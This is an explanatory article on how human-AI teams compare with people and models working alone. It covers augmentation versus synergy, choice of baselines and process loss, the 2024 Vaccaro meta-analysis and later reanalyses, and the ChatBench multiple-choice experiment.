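# Human-AI teams compared with people and models working alone

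## The ways of working compared and what counts as outperforming

Human-AI collaboration is work in which at least one person and at least one artificial intelligence system contribute to the same task. A doctor may read a scan with a model's suggestion on the screen, or a programmer may hand part of a job to a coding agent and check the result. Researchers in medicine, management, psychology and computer science study it mostly by experiment. They give the same kind of task to people alone, to a model alone and to the two together, and compare the scores. Their conclusions often disagree, partly because the same set of scores can count as a success or a failure depending on which scores the researchers compare.

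### Four modes, and several kinds of hybrid

In solo mode, one person does the task without AI. In model-alone mode, a model does it with no human help beyond the instructions. In hybrid mode, at least one person and at least one model work on the same task. In team mode, several people or several models work on the same task, and the difference between those two kinds of team always matters. The modes can overlap, so two colleagues who share a chatbot are both a team and a hybrid.

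Hybrids differ widely in who does what. In the form studied most often, the model gives a recommendation, sometimes with a confidence level or an explanation, and the person then decides. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, reviewed 106 experiments, and in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after input from the AI. Some experimenters show the advice only after the person has committed to an answer, which yields an unaided and an aided answer from the same person on the same case. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, point out that this does not work when earlier choices affect later ones, as when today's stock order determines what is on the shelf next week.

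In a conversation, the person asks, reads the reply, objects or asks for more, and reaches an answer over several turns. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) distinguishes this from merely choosing between one's own answer and the model's, based on the answers each can produce. Someone who only chooses must end with one of those two answers, but an exchange of information can produce a different one, such as a diagnosis that neither had proposed at the start.

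In human review, the model does the work and the person approves, edits or rejects it. The characteristic failure is false acceptance, where the reviewer approves work that fails the objective checks. A person can also steer the model without approving each step. In one version of Baek and colleagues' inventory game, the model placed the orders and players could send it written guidance every four periods.

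In pooling, the person and the model answer separately, and a fixed rule, such as an average or a confidence-weighted vote, combines their answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) treat pooling as a separate case in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They write that gains over both the person and the model are well documented when a statistical rule combines independent judgments, but that researchers do not yet understand well when such gains appear among people who interact with a model's output. It makes sense to keep the two kinds of result separate because, under pooling, neither the person nor the model can persuade the other to abandon a right answer.

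### Augmentation and synergy

There are two standard tests of whether a hybrid outperforms:

Augmentation = hybrid score − person's score

Synergy = hybrid score − the larger of the person's score and the model's score

In an invented example, a person working alone scores 60, a model alone scores 70, and the two together score 66. Augmentation is 66 − 60 = +6, and synergy is 66 − 70 = −4. A paper on this experiment could truthfully report either that AI assistance improved people's work or that the AI did better alone.

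Some researchers call synergy complementarity. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) requires the hybrid to be more accurate than either the person or the model. Augmentation and synergy have the same value when the person is stronger than the model. They differ only when the model is stronger, so the choice between them matters more as models improve.

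Measuring augmentation shows whether someone who will do the task anyway should use the model. Vaccaro and colleagues note that this is a sensible question when legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. It is also the natural test for misuse. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that tests of whether a model could help someone build a bioweapon are essentially tests of a human-AI team, and that testing the model alone would greatly understate the risk.

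Synergy helps with a different decision, which is whether to keep both the person and the model on a task or give it to whichever does it better. In the invented scores, a person who copied the model's answer every time would get 70, an augmentation of +10, while contributing nothing. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) makes this point about the many studies that offered people advice from a more accurate AI. Those people could improve just by always following the advice, which makes it unclear why they are involved at all, unless ethics or law requires it.

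An experiment with no model-alone mode can measure augmentation only, and most experiments are of this kind. In the October 2026 data of Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), whose *AutoAnalysis* is an automated and regularly updated pool of published experiments, only 171 of 1,955 measured effects came with a score for the AI alone; hybrids averaged 0.53 standard deviations above people alone and, in that small subset, 0.35 below the better of the two. (These figures are Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.)

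Totals give no clue to where a hybrid gained and lost its points. For that, Campagner and colleagues sort every case by whether the person's own judgment, the model's answer and the final decision were right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Suppose the final decision always follows the person and the model when they agree. Then only the disagreements can make a difference. Here is one way the invented scores could arise over 100 yes-or-no cases, at a point each:

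| Who was right alone | Cases | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 45 | 45 |
| Only the person | 15 | 9 |
| Only the model | 25 | 12 |
| Neither | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 66 |

The hybrid gained 12 right answers from the model and lost 6 that the person got right when working alone, which gives the +6 over the person. It corrected 9 of the model's errors but rejected 13 of its right answers, which gives the −4 against the model. It would have scored 85 if it had always chosen the right answer when either the person or the model had it.

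That ceiling depends on error correlation, meaning how far the person and the model tend to go wrong on the same cases. If all 60 of the person's right answers had been among the model's 70, perfect judgment would have scored 70 as well, and no way of choosing between the two could have produced synergy. The solo scores of 60 and 70 would have been exactly the same. This is one reason to accept the claim of Kulveit and colleagues that testing a model alone answers a different question from testing it with people. (They would keep standalone tests as a cheap first screen, and use real participants for systems close to deployment.)

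Synergy is also only a relative measure. Ferrario and colleagues stress that very unskilled people and a highly inaccurate model can achieve it by performing less badly together than either does alone. If a person scores 20, a model 25 and the hybrid 30, the synergy is +5, even though none of the three performs well enough to use.

### Group averages and individual pairs

There are two ways to calculate "the better of the two" across an experiment's participants. The group baseline is the people's average score or the model's average score, whichever is larger. The individual baseline takes the larger of the person's score and the model's for each participant, then averages these scores.

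The individual baseline is always at least as high as the other baseline. The better member of each pair scores at least as high as both the person and the model, so the average score of the better members is at least as high as the people's average and the model's average. It is higher than both averages whenever some people beat the model and others lose to it.

In an example with two people, a model scores 70, Ana scores 50 alone and Ben scores 80 alone. The two people average 65, so the group baseline is the model's 70. The individual baseline is the average of the better score in each pair, which is the model's 70 for Ana and Ben's own 80 for Ben, so it is 75. When both work with the model, Ana scores 70, which only matches the model, and Ben scores 76, which is worse than he did alone. Their average of 73 is 3 points above the group baseline and 2 points below the individual one, so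 an analyst using the group baseline would report synergy and one using the individual baseline would deny it.

Baek and colleagues describe a purer version of the problem, in which weak participants copy the model and strong ones ignore it. Ana would then get 70 and Ben 80, for an average of 75 and an apparent synergy of 5 points, although neither scored higher than they could have without collaborating. The choice of baseline also changed the result in their own data. On a normalised profit score, players with the model's advice beat the group baseline by an average of 0.050 across three products, but beat the individual baseline by an average of only about 0.019. The individual-baseline estimates for the three products were 0.048, −0.012 and 0.022, and only the first was clearly distinguishable from zero.

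The right baseline depends on the decision. An employer choosing one arrangement for the whole staff should use the group baseline. The individual baseline suits someone who can tell in advance which people beat the model and would let those people work alone. The individual baseline is hard to beat, and short tests probably make it harder to beat than it should be, because the higher of two noisy scores partly reflects luck. If a person and a model have equal true ability, the score of the "better member" will, on average, overstate that ability.

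### Process loss and nominal teams

Psychologists who study groups of people faced the same difficulty decades before language models. In work published in 1966 and 1972, the social psychologist Ivan Steiner proposed a simple equation:

Actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

Potential productivity is what the members of a team could achieve if they fully used their relevant knowledge and skills. Process loss is the part of that potential lost through poor coordination, low motivation or other faults in how they work together. In the table of 100 cases above, the person and the model could have scored 85 but scored 66, so the process loss was 19 points.

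To measure process loss in a real team, researchers need an estimate of the team's potential. They usually get one from a nominal team, a set of people who work separately and whose best or combined answer counts as the team's. This comparison is fair because adding people raises the chance of success even if they never meet. Suppose each of three people solves 60% of a set of puzzles, and their successes are independent. The chance that at least one of them solves a given puzzle is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. A real team of three that solves 80% does 20 points better than a single person, but its process loss is about 14 points.

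However, someone must be able to recognise the right answer, which is easy with a combination that opens a lock but often hard with a medical diagnosis. If the researcher can only take a majority vote among the three (on yes-or-no questions, say), the nominal team gets about 65%, far below the real team's 80%. So a claim that a team beat a nominal team means little unless we know how the researchers combined the separate answers.

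Brainstorming studies usually build a nominal group's list by merging the lists of people who worked alone and removing duplicates. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Mullen and colleagues, 1991) pooled earlier studies and found that groups who brainstormed together generally produced fewer and worse ideas than nominal groups, with heavier losses in larger groups.

A much broader experiment, in *The Task Space*, had 1,231 people work on a selection from 20 tasks at three levels of complexity, either alone or in groups of three or six. No AI was involved. The researchers formed nominal groups by randomly drawing people who had done the same version of the task alone. Real groups beat a randomly chosen member of the nominal group in 93% of the 120 group conditions and beat its best member in 26%. In one task, thinking of ways to categorize food, groups produced about 1.6 times as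 many ideas as the best individual, which seems to contradict the brainstorming research. The researchers attributed the conflict to scoring, because brainstorming studies compare a group's ideas with the merged list of everyone in the nominal group, while this experiment compared them with one person's list.

For a hybrid, the equivalent of a nominal team is the person's and the model's separate answers, pooled. Suppose a doctor and a chatbot score 66 after talking, while a simple rule applied to their separate answers scores 72. The conversation has then lowered the score by 6 points, a loss that wouldn't be visible if the pair were compared only with the doctor alone, who scores 60.

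### Equal time and equal attempts

The comparison with a model alone should be as fair as the comparison with people. Someone using a chatbot may ask the same question three times and discard the weak replies, so the human-AI team gets three attempts from the model and a person to choose among them. The team should be compared with a model that also gets three attempts and an automatic way to choose the best one.

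Suppose the model gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right in one attempt, and the hybrid gets 74% after three replies from the model. Synergy is then +4 percentage points measured against the single attempt. But a majority vote over three attempts by the model alone gets about 78% if its errors are independent, and measured against that, synergy is −4. On tasks where a program can check the answer, one success in three attempts is enough, and the model alone would reach 97%. The 78% and 97% are upper estimates, because a model that gets a question wrong will often get it wrong again in the same way. Experimenters therefore have to run the extra attempts instead of calculating their results.

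Repeated runs can also give a stable estimate of how well a single attempt does. Baek and colleagues ran their automated system 100 times on each inventory problem and averaged the profits. Using the best of the 100 runs would set a far higher standard, and an unfair one unless the human players could also draw on 100 runs.

The same principle applies to tools and time. If the person in the hybrid can search the web or run a test suite, the model alone and the person alone should have the same access. The person working alone should also get as much time as the person in the hybrid, or the experimenters should report time as a separate result. Ferrario and colleagues criticize the usual definition of complementarity for leaving out the size of the gain and the effort, decision time, training and monitoring it requires. They want researchers to aim for "efficient complementarity", in which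 the gain is large enough to justify what it requires. A hybrid that adds one point of accuracy but doubles the time a radiologist spends on each scan passes the synergy test, but a hospital might reasonably reject it.

### Which people, tasks and sessions enter the comparison

Even with the right baseline, a fair comparison requires comparable people and tasks in each mode. Randomly assigning people or tasks to modes evens out differences in skill and motivation on average. In the inventory experiment, each participant was assigned three problems to play, one under each of three arrangements, with the arrangements randomly matched to the problems.

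Difficulty skew arises when one way of working gets harder tasks than another. If managers send their hardest problems to the people with AI tools, the tools can look useless or harmful even if they help on every problem.

An eligibility filter is a rule for which sessions to include in the analysis, such as only those that participants finished. It can make a mode look better than it is if struggling participants tend to give up in that mode, because its average then excludes their poor results.

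A paired comparison takes the difference in score between two ways of working on each task, then averages those differences. A hard task lowers both scores, so task difficulty largely cancels out.

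## A review of 106 experiments and its reanalysis

A single experiment cannot show whether people and AI usually do better together, because its result depends on the task, participants and model. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments to estimate an average. Human-AI teams did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone.

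### How the authors reached an average

In July 2023 the researchers searched three databases for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They found 5,126, of which 74 met their criteria. A paper had to be in English, describe an original experiment and give enough statistics to calculate an effect. It also had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, which excluded the many papers that didn't test the AI by itself.

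Many of the 106 experiments in these papers had several conditions or measures of performance, so the review has 370 effect sizes, each a Hedges' g. For synergy, the comparison is with the group baseline. If a hybrid scored 69%, the AI 73% and people less than 73%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, g would be about −0.4. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

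They could not simply average the 370 numbers. An experiment that compares six kinds of AI advice with one control group yields six effects, but if that control group happens to be unusually weak, all six come out too high. The authors' three-level model allows for this by treating each effect as a sum:

Observed effect = overall average + deviation of the experiment + deviation of the effect within its experiment + sampling error

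The model estimates how large each kind of deviation tends to be, so six effects from one experiment count for less than six from six separate experiments.

The average synergy was g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. The average augmentation was 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). Dropping any one effect, experiment or paper left the synergy average between −0.28 and −0.19. The augmentation figure is less secure because less precise experiments tended to show larger gains over people alone, which can happen when researchers don't publish small studies with disappointing results. There was no such pattern for synergy.

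### The same effects against four baselines

Vaccaro and colleagues compared the hybrids with four different baselines:

| Baseline | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The worse of the two | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

The hybrids beat people and did at least about as well as the AI, but they lost to the better of the two. This is possible because people are better in some experiments and the AI is better in others. Suppose people score 80, the AI 60 and the hybrid 75 in one experiment, while people score 60, the AI 80 and the hybrid 75 in another. On average, the hybrid is 5 points ahead of both people and the AI, but it is 5 points behind the better of the two in each experiment.

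So the −0.23 is a loss compared with knowing whether the person or the AI is stronger at each task and using the stronger one. On these data, an organisation that had to give every task to people or every task to AI would have had no clear reason to prefer either option to the human-AI hybrids.

### Who was better alone

The authors found that synergy differed most by whether people or the AI did better alone. It averaged −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) in the 249 effects where the AI did better and 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) in the 121 where people did.

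Part of this contrast follows from the definitions, since synergy equals augmentation when people are stronger than the AI, and AI advice usually helps people at least a little. A separate model fitted to those 121 effects estimated both at 0.39. People gained more from working with AI when the AI was stronger (0.74, against 0.40 when people were stronger), but to show synergy they then had to beat the AI's higher score.

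The overall average therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The AI was stronger in about two-thirds of the effects, and weighting the two group averages, −0.54 and 0.46, by the number of effects in each gives about −0.21, close to the published figure. An even split would have given about −0.04. If models overtake people on more tasks, the overall average will probably fall further, even if nobody gets worse at working with them.

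The authors illustrate the contrast with an experiment by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong. Participants saw a hotel review or a picture of a bird with an AI's prediction, and some also saw a description of how accurate the AI was on cases of that type. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same for both tasks.

| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Classifying birds |
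|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Augmentation | +14 points | +9 points |
| Synergy | −4 points | +9 points |

On the review task, people alone did little better than chance. Seeing the AI's predictions raised their accuracy by 14 percentage points, but always accepting those predictions would have raised it by 18. On the bird task, people alone were more accurate than the AI, and using it raised their accuracy by 9 points.

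Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. A rough calculation gives an idea of how big that difference may have been. Suppose the person's errors and the AI's are independent, and the final answer is right when both are right and wrong when both are wrong. Knowing when to trust the AI then matters only in cases where exactly one of them is right.

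For the reviews, exactly one of the two is right in about 48% of cases, and it is the AI in 69% of them. Participants' score implies that they settled only about 60% of these cases correctly, so they would have done better by always siding with the AI. For the birds, exactly one is right in about 36% of cases, and it is the person in 61% of them. Participants' score implies that they settled about 86% of these correctly. The percentages would change if the errors overlapped more or less than assumed, and two tasks are far too few to establish the explanation. But they show that an AI of fixed accuracy can produce synergy or a loss depending on what the person knows.

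### Deciding and creating

Synergy also differed by type of task. It averaged −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) in decision tasks, where participants chose among options or gave a number, and 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) in creation tasks, which asked for an open-ended response such as a piece of text. The difference was statistically significant, but the creation average was not clearly above zero and came from only 34 effects, compared with 336 for decision tasks.

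Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks may suit human-AI teams because these tasks mix parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two.

This may be right, but the review's figures allow for a simpler explanation. Human-AI teams beat the AI alone by 1.07 in creation tasks and by only 0.22 in decision tasks, while their gains over people were fairly similar (0.52 and 0.65). The AI systems of 2020 to 2023 were apparently weaker than the participants at creating things. The advantage of creation tasks could therefore come largely from people being better than the AI at them, and it would shrink as models learned to write and code. The review analysed each factor in a separate regression, which cannot distinguish these explanations.

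If dividing up the work helps, experiments that do it deliberately should show synergy, but only three experiments in the review fixed the division in advance. In one, physical therapists gave an AI system feedback on its analysis of a patient, and the system then made the assessment. It was 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI without their input. In another, a model classified the images on which its predicted reliability was higher than a person's and passed the rest to people. This gave 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, people who edited an AI's summaries of online posts got a quality score of 5.5 out of 7, lower than the 5.8 for people who wrote their own. The average effect over the three experiments was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the work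 in advance helps.

Explanations of the AI's output and statements of its confidence had received much more attention from researchers, but neither made a detectable difference to synergy. Synergy averaged −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them, and −0.12 with confidence levels and −0.29 without them.

### Differences between experiments and between years

The results varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute about 98% of the variation in synergy to real differences and the rest to sampling error. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects was about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 42% of them are positive even though the average is negative. The observed share was similar in decision tasks scored by accuracy, where 140 of 315 effects (44%) were positive. The average is therefore a poor guide to what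 would happen in a particular hospital or office.

Average synergy also rose over time, from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in the first half of 2023. Papers from 2022 and 2023 account for 195 of the 370 effects. The intervals for those two years (−0.39 to 0.42 and −0.21 to 0.44) extend well to both sides of zero, so Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe the review as finding no overall effect in either direction for 2022–23. Anyone who cites the −0.23 average should probably mention this later result.

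Vaccaro and colleagues see possible signs of progress here, perhaps because researchers had begun to design experiments with synergy in mind. A change in the tasks or systems would also explain the trend. The hybrids' lead over people hardly changed between 2020 and 2022 (0.64, 0.60 and 0.58), while their margin over the AI alone rose from −0.21 to 0.82. We would expect this pattern if the later experiments happened to use AI that was weaker relative to the participants, even without any improvement in how people and AI worked together.

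### What the referees objected to

According to the *Peer Review Information* that Nature Human Behaviour published with the article, the authors first submitted a review of only 25 papers, together with new experiments in which people wrote web pages with GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. One referee thought the experiments added little and advised the authors to concentrate on the review. The authors dropped the experiments and expanded the review to 74 papers.

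Another referee doubted that average performance was the right thing to measure, arguing that hospitals and courts keep people involved because they worry about rare but serious errors, and that an average can miss this benefit entirely. In an invented example, a model reading 1,000 scans alone makes 30 errors, including 5 missed tumours, while a doctor using the model makes 40 errors, including 1 missed tumour. The model is more accurate, at 97% to 96%. But if a missed tumour counts as much as 20 false alarms, the model's errors add up to 125 and the pair's to 59. The authors accepted the point and recommended measures that weight errors by their severity. They did not recalculate their average of −0.23 in that way, so the objection still applies to it.

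The same referee noted that researchers tend to pick tasks on which AI already performs well, which makes synergy hard to achieve. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that the tasks in their sample may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. They point out that their rules exclude tasks that a person and an AI can do together but neither can do alone, which would be the clearest cases of synergy.

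Another objection was to the term "weak synergy", which the authors had used when a hybrid beat only one of its two members. A referee argued that a strong AI that improves a weaker person's performance is doing what a search engine or a word processor does, and suggested "augmentation", which the authors adopted.

### Why few of the experiments involved a conversation

The review covered papers only up to June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Few researchers could have run an experiment with it and published a peer-reviewed paper in that time. The inclusion rules narrowed the selection further. Vaccaro and colleagues report that much of the early research on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) dealt with users' attitudes and experiences, and that the studies that measured performance usually didn't measure how the AI performed alone.

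Most of the experiments tested a fixed recommendation. Berger and colleagues, who later coded the same 370 effects in more detail, found that the system offered one specific solution in 283 of them and several in another 85. In 236, participants saw the AI's output while they were making up their minds, and in 114, after they had decided for themselves. None of the data came from routine work. In 65 effects, the experimenters had produced the "AI" output themselves, a method known as Wizard of Oz.

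A person given a fixed recommendation can do little except accept or reject it. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro argues that generative AI suits collaboration better than earlier systems because people can draft, edit and rework material with it over several rounds, but the 2024 review could hardly test this claim.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger and colleagues proposed another reason for the negative average. Participants rarely saw the correct answer after each case, and without this outcome feedback it is hard to learn when to trust the AI. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice round. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback in any condition, and the conditions with feedback supplied 98 of the 370 effects.

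The team then compared synergy with and without feedback, using a Bayesian meta-regression that accounts for publication bias. The ranges in the table are 95% credible intervals. If the model's assumptions hold, each has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

| Effects | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI gave explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
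| AI gave no explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the right answer. A participant who sees which features the AI relied on, and then learns that it was wrong, can start to recognise the kinds of cases it gets wrong. Someone who never learns the answer can only judge whether the explanation sounds convincing. If this is correct, it would account for why explanations seemed to make no difference in the 2024 review, which averaged the few conditions with feedback together with the many without.

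The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. No study varied feedback experimentally, so every comparison in the table is between different studies, which also differed in tasks, participants and AI systems. Only 24 effects involved both explanations and feedback, and they came from a handful of papers on tasks such as predicting whether offenders would reoffend, classifying product reviews and identifying leaves. Researchers who give feedback may also choose tasks that people can learn quickly.

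The researchers reran the analysis 12 times, each time adding one other feature of the studies, and the direction of the results did not change. This makes it less likely that a single confounding feature explains the results, but it cannot rule out several acting together.

The results also don't establish that feedback produces synergy, since both intervals for feedback in the first two rows of the table include zero. The analysis better supports the claim that feedback and synergy go together when the AI provides explanations. The estimated difference in that case was 0.60 (0 to 0.94), with a 97% probability that it is above zero. Across all the studies, the difference was 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69). The clearest result in the table is the loss among people who got explanations without feedback.

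The reanalysis could also understate the effect of learning. Most studies reported only average performance over the whole session, which combines early cases with later ones, when participants may have worked out how to use the AI. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when the task gave them informative signals.

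Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), the October press release for the published paper, presents the result as evidence that the earlier conclusion was too pessimistic. That seems a fair criticism of how the original experiments were designed. It is less clear how much the finding would help at work, where the right answer may arrive months later or never. Stefan Herzog, one of the lead researchers, says a chatbot could make feedback easier to give and more personal, but its answers can be wrong, so they do not count as independent feedback.

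### Reviews of generative AI

More recent meta-analyses cover the systems that the 2024 review mostly missed. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared the creativity of ideas from people with and without generative AI. Over 21 observations, the people with AI did better by g = 0.273 (0.018 to 0.528). The gain is modest, and its interval only just excludes zero.

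The much larger *AutoAnalysis*, also by Vaccaro and colleagues, uses AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. Unlike the 2024 review, it includes only experiments with generative AI of any kind, which excludes simple predictive models and Wizard-of-Oz set-ups, and it does not require a score for the AI alone. By October 2026 its pool contained 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier review.

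The overall pattern was still much the same, with augmentation of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) and synergy of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The apparent improvement of 2022 and 2023 did not carry over to generative AI. Removing 8 outlying experiments brought synergy to −0.20, a smaller loss.

Only 54 of the 451 experiments had tested the AI alone, however, and the authors warn that these may differ systematically from the others. For instance, researchers might be more likely to report the AI's own score when they expect it to be high, which would lower the average synergy. Papers also had to be peer reviewed, which takes time, so the results probably apply more to models from a few years ago than to those of late 2026.

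The automated extraction may also have introduced errors. The authors had a second AI agent, built on a different company's model, recheck random samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The authors' own checks were just as small, and they call for larger independent audits.

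Some patterns in the new data bear on the earlier explanations. Generative AI clearly outperformed people on decision tasks but was closer to them on creation tasks. Experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of the work showed more augmentation and more synergy than the others, which fits the tentative result from the three experiments of 2024. AI explanations were now associated with larger gains over people alone. The authors treat these patterns as leads for new experiments because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and because studies that divide up the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

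## Answering test questions alone and with a chatbot

Few of the experiments in these reviews both let people converse with a model and tested the model alone. Multiple-choice questions make it easy to do both, because a person, a model, or the two in conversation can answer the same question and a computer can mark the answer. In the largest experiment of this kind, people did much better with a chatbot than without one. Whether they also did better than the chatbot alone depends on how the researchers tested the chatbot.

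### The same questions for people, models and pairs

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 questions from MMLU, a standard test for language models. The questions cover elementary, high-school and college mathematics, conceptual physics and moral reasoning. Online participants in the United States answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot. A random half used GPT-4o, a strong OpenAI model from 2024, and the rest used Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. Participants earned ten cents for each right answer on top of a $5 fee. They could send up to 20 messages per question but could not copy and paste the question into the chat.

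The researchers also randomly assigned participants to either an "answer-first" group, which had to answer each of the nine questions alone before opening the chat, or a "direct" group, which could use the chatbot immediately.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed 11,008 answers from 667 people in this experiment. In the November 2026 version of the paper, people alone got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o alone got 71% and Llama alone got 39%. People working with either model did better than both people alone and that model alone.

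However, the models' scores of 71% and 39% come from a test in which they had to reply with a single letter, which left them no room to reason. Chang and colleagues also gave the models each question without further instructions, let them respond at any length, and then extracted the final answer. This is much closer to how a chatbot normally responds. The table shows the results of both versions. Its last two rows are averages of Chang and colleagues' results for the five subjects, weighted by the number of questions.

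| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Model alone, single letter | 71% | 39% |
| Model alone, free text | 87% | 64% |
| Person with the model | 78% | 69% to 73% |

People using GPT-4o scored 7 points above the model alone on the single-letter test and 9 points below it on the free-text test. The free-text test is the fairer comparison because the participants' chatbot could also write out its reasoning. The 9-point deficit is consistent with the average loss that Vaccaro and colleagues found across the literature.

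People with Llama scored higher than Llama alone, by 5 percentage points in the direct group and 9 in the answer-first group. But this advantage depends on using Llama alone as the baseline in all five subjects. People alone did far better than Llama on the moral questions (79% to 49%), while Llama did at least as well as people in the other four subjects. Choosing the better of the two in each subject would have given an average of about 70%, roughly what people with Llama scored. On the moral questions, people with Llama scored 72% to 74%, slightly worse than people alone, although that difference could be due to chance.

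To find out why GPT-4o did worse with a person than by itself, Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o had got right in all 50 of its free-text attempts. The model had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. Most participants had not typed anything close to the original question, and they often left out information needed to solve it. So people lost most of these points because of what they asked, and fewer because they rejected a right answer.

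The ban on pasting probably made this loss larger. Chang and colleagues defend it by arguing that real users usually have a question in their heads and no text to copy. That seems reasonable for many everyday questions, but less so for problems the user already has in a document.

### Estimating skill and difficulty separately

In the direct group, nobody answered the same question both alone and with the chatbot, so a person might have had easy questions alone and hard ones with help. Reweighting the results to a common mix of difficulty would correct for this on average, but Riedl and Weidmann also wanted to estimate people's abilities. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each person's ability at the same time.

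Their model gives each question a difficulty, β, for people working alone. Each person has a solo ability, θ, and a separate ability with AI, κ. A further number for each question, γ, allows it to become relatively harder or easier when people have a chatbot. The chance of a right answer is then:

Alone: P(right) = f(θ − β)

With the chatbot: P(right) = f(κ − (β + γ))

where f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

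The function f turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is one unit lower, 27%.

Suppose a participant named Petra has a solo ability of 0.5 and an ability with AI of 1.5. She answers an easy question (β = −1) alone and a hard question (β = 1) with the chatbot. To keep the arithmetic simple, γ is 0 for both questions.

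Easy question, alone: f(0.5 + 1) = f(1.5) = 82%

Hard question, with the chatbot: f(1.5 − 1) = f(0.5) = 62%

By the equations, Petra's chance of answering the hard question alone is f(0.5 − 1) = f(−0.5) = 38%, so the chatbot raises her chance on that question by 24 points, to 62%. Comparing that 62% directly with her 82% alone on the easy question would suggest that the chatbot lowers her chance by 20 points. On the easy question, the chatbot would raise her chance only from 82% to 92%, even though the difference between her two abilities is the same.

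The researchers observe only right and wrong answers, and a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain them. This works because people answered overlapping sets of questions. About 20 people answered each question, roughly 5 of them alone and 15 with a chatbot. A question's estimated difficulty goes up if people who did well on other questions got it wrong, and a person's estimated ability goes up if they got a question right that most people got wrong.

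Three solo answers provide little information about a person's ability, so the statistical model moves each estimate towards the group average. Someone who answers all three questions correctly gets a high estimate, but not an extreme one. Even so, the typical uncertainty about a person's solo ability (0.91) is larger than the estimated spread between people (0.85). Riedl and Weidmann therefore make claims only about the whole group, not about individuals.

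### How much people gained, and who gained most

After adjusting for question difficulty and individual ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. They call these gains synergy, but the gains are augmentation because they are measured against people working alone. In an earlier version of the paper, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) estimated gains of 29 and 23 points. Both versions used data from 667 people, so the estimates seem fairly sensitive to the details of the analysis.

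They also used the model to simulate each person answering each question both alone and with a chatbot. With GPT-4o, 29% of answers changed from wrong to right and 8.6% from right to wrong. With Llama, the figures were 25% and 12.3%. The net gains are about 20 and 13 points, slightly smaller than the main estimates.

The answer-first group allows a more direct check because its members answered the same questions twice. Across both chatbots, Chang and colleagues found that people corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Simulated people corrected about 70% of their wrong answers with GPT-4o and spoiled about 15% of their right ones. With Llama, they corrected about 60% and spoiled about 21%. Real participants changed their answers less in both directions, perhaps because people tend to keep an answer they have just given.

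Riedl and Weidmann report that most of the harm with GPT-4o (5.6 of the 8.6 points) occurred on questions where the model's advice was right. They conclude that, as models improve, the remaining problem will be how people and models interact. But "right" here means that the model answered correctly in the single-letter test. GPT-4o often failed to give the right answer in conversations about questions it could solve, so much of this harm may have occurred because people never got the right answer from it.

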